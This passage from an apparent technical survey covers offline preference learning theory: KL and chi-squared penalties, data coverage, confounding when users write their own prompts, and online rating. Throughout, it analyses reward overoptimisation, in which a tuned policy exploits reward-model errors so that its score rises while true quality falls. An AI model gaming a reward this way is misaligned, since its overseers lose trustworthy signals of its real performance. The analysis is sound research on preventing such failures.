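A KL term can also provide coverage. If the base model wrote the rated responses and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential formula implies that no response becomes more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the base model. This limit is 2.7 for τ = 1 but 22,026 for τ = 0.1. Liu (2026) proves in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that the reference policy's data still cover the best policy for sequences with random transitions, though more weakly for rare events. If τ is at least 1.4 times the effective number of steps,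 a pessimistic learner needs no separate coverage assumption. When the KL term is weak and many actions are rarely seen, a learner that uses plain estimates can lose a constant fraction of the achievable value in cases where a pessimistic learner does not.

In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) give a guarantee for Q-learning with a KL term but without pessimism. It multiplies the required data by exp( H(H+1)/τ ) for H steps, which is about ten trillion for five steps and τ = 1. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty removes that factor. They also point out that the reference policy may differ from the policy that gathered the data, in which case the KL term no longer keeps the learner near the data. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) reach the 1/n rate without pessimism in two-player games, a common model of learning from pairwise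 preferences. But the data must cover everything either player might do while the other plays its equilibrium policy, which is a much stronger requirement.

These theorems measure loss on the objective that includes the KL term, so a policy can score almost perfectly and still earn far less than the highest possible true reward. They also assume compliance. Ji and colleagues, for example, assume that every logged reward is the true reward plus random noise, regardless of who gave it.

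### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, return to the true reward and argue that KL is too weak to prevent *overoptimisation*, where a policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls. They replace the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio itself and maximise

E_π[ r̂(x,y) − τ · π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

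The average ratio is, up to constants, the chi-squared divergence. Conservative Q-learning subtracts the same ratio from its value estimates.

Their reason for choosing it is a bound on how errors transfer. If ε² is the reward model's average squared error on pairs of responses from the reference policy, its average error on responses from π is at most of order

ε · √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref) )

Unlike KL, the chi-squared divergence therefore indicates how far to trust the reward model for a new policy. For rewards between 0 and R, the new penalty also limits any response to roughly 1 + R/τ times its original probability, compared with exp(R/τ) under the KL penalty. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,026.

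Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses. The base model gives the first, which has a true reward of 0.5, half of the time. The second and third each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, so quite possibly neither has been rated. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, and the reward model may swap their rewards. The fourth has a true reward of 0. If the reward model does make that error, then for n = 1,000 and τ = 0.05 the KL-tuned policy gives the unrated response with a true reward of 0 96 percent of the time, and its average true reward is about 0.02. Huang and colleagues' method, which uses a KL term alongside the chi-squared one, gives that response 0.5 percent of the time and has an average true reward of about 0.50. A larger τ would protect the KL-tuned policy from this error but would also stop it from learning much, and Huang and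 colleagues prove that no value of τ works well in a harder version of the problem.

The χPO algorithm changes one line of direct preference optimization, a common method that tunes the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy χPO learns performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The best τ depends on quantities the developer does not know. The proof also assumes that one reward function explains everybody's choices, and the paper shows that without this assumption, single-policy coverage is not enough for any algorithm.

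### People who choose their own prompts

Many comparisons come from users who type a question and pick the better of two answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the user's choice as the outcome. Exchangeability then requires that the people who rate one kind of text do not differ systematically from those who rate another. This assumption fails when users write their own prompts, because their aims influence both what they ask and what they like.

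They give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts write 90 percent of the technical prompts, and 80 percent of experts but only 20 percent of other people prefer the detailed answer. In the log, 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent of preferences are for detail. That average is correct as long as the mix of people asking stays the same. The model draws its responses at random given the prompt, so users' aims cannot influence which answers they see. But if new users join and experts come to write only 30 percent of technical prompts, the true figure falls to 38 percent, while the reward model still scores the detailed answer higher. With 10,000 ratings b is tiny, and both answers may be equally likely under the base model, in which case neither penalty helps.

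To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and others judged harmlessness on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. This made it possible to vary how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt. Each reward model received the rater's aim as an input and had to predict which response that rater would prefer:

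| Training pairs where aim and prompt match | Ordinary model, matched tests | Ordinary model, mismatched tests | Adversarial model, matched tests | Adversarial model, mismatched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. As aims and prompts become more closely linked, accuracy rises on matched pairs and falls on mismatched ones. A developer who tests only on held-out data from the same users sees accuracy rise. Training discourages the adversarial model from encoding the rater's aim in its summary of the text, which helps as long as some mismatched pairs exist. When there are none, overlap fails completely and the advantage disappears. Real datasets seldom record the rater's aim, so the problem is harder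 outside the experiment.

Overlap can also be poor among the qualities of the responses. In another dataset, UltraFeedback, truthful responses also tend to follow instructions well, with a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained on sets of 15,000 comparisons with different correlations. At a correlation of 0.6, accuracy was 67.8 percent on similar pairs but 59.7 percent on conflicting pairs, where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. At 0.9, the figures were 67.6 and 57.8 percent. Only conflicting pairs show how much each quality matters. If the qualities follow a normal distribution, these pairs make up half of the data at zero correlation, 30 percent at 0.6 and 14 percent at 0.9.

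They recommend assigning prompts to raters at random, asking raters for their reasons and generating pairs of responses that differ in a single quality.

### Rating new samples during training

The strongest reply to these worries is that language models need not learn offline. A developer can draw new responses from the partly tuned model, pay people to rate them and update the reward model, as often as the budget allows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces overoptimisation but consider the feedback too costly in many settings.

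New ratings correct the error that pessimism is meant to prevent. In the example with four responses, the KL-tuned policy gives the worthless response 96 percent of the time, so the first hundred new samples would expose it. Rare outputs are harder to catch. If a policy gives a harmful response once in 10,000 conversations, a batch of 1,000 samples has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. A service with a million conversations a day would give that response about 100 times daily.

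New ratings are still confounded by users' aims if they come from people who write their own prompts. Removing this confounding requires random assignment. Neither kind of rating reflects harms that raters cannot see. If 70 percent of raters prefer a piece of code that looks tidy but contains a security flaw, 100,000 new ratings will only give a more precise estimate of that preference.

Developers also cannot gather ratings in advance for the event in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because it has not happened yet. Protection against it has to be in place while the system is running, so both the pessimistic imitator and the Golden Handcuffs agent need someone to hand control to.
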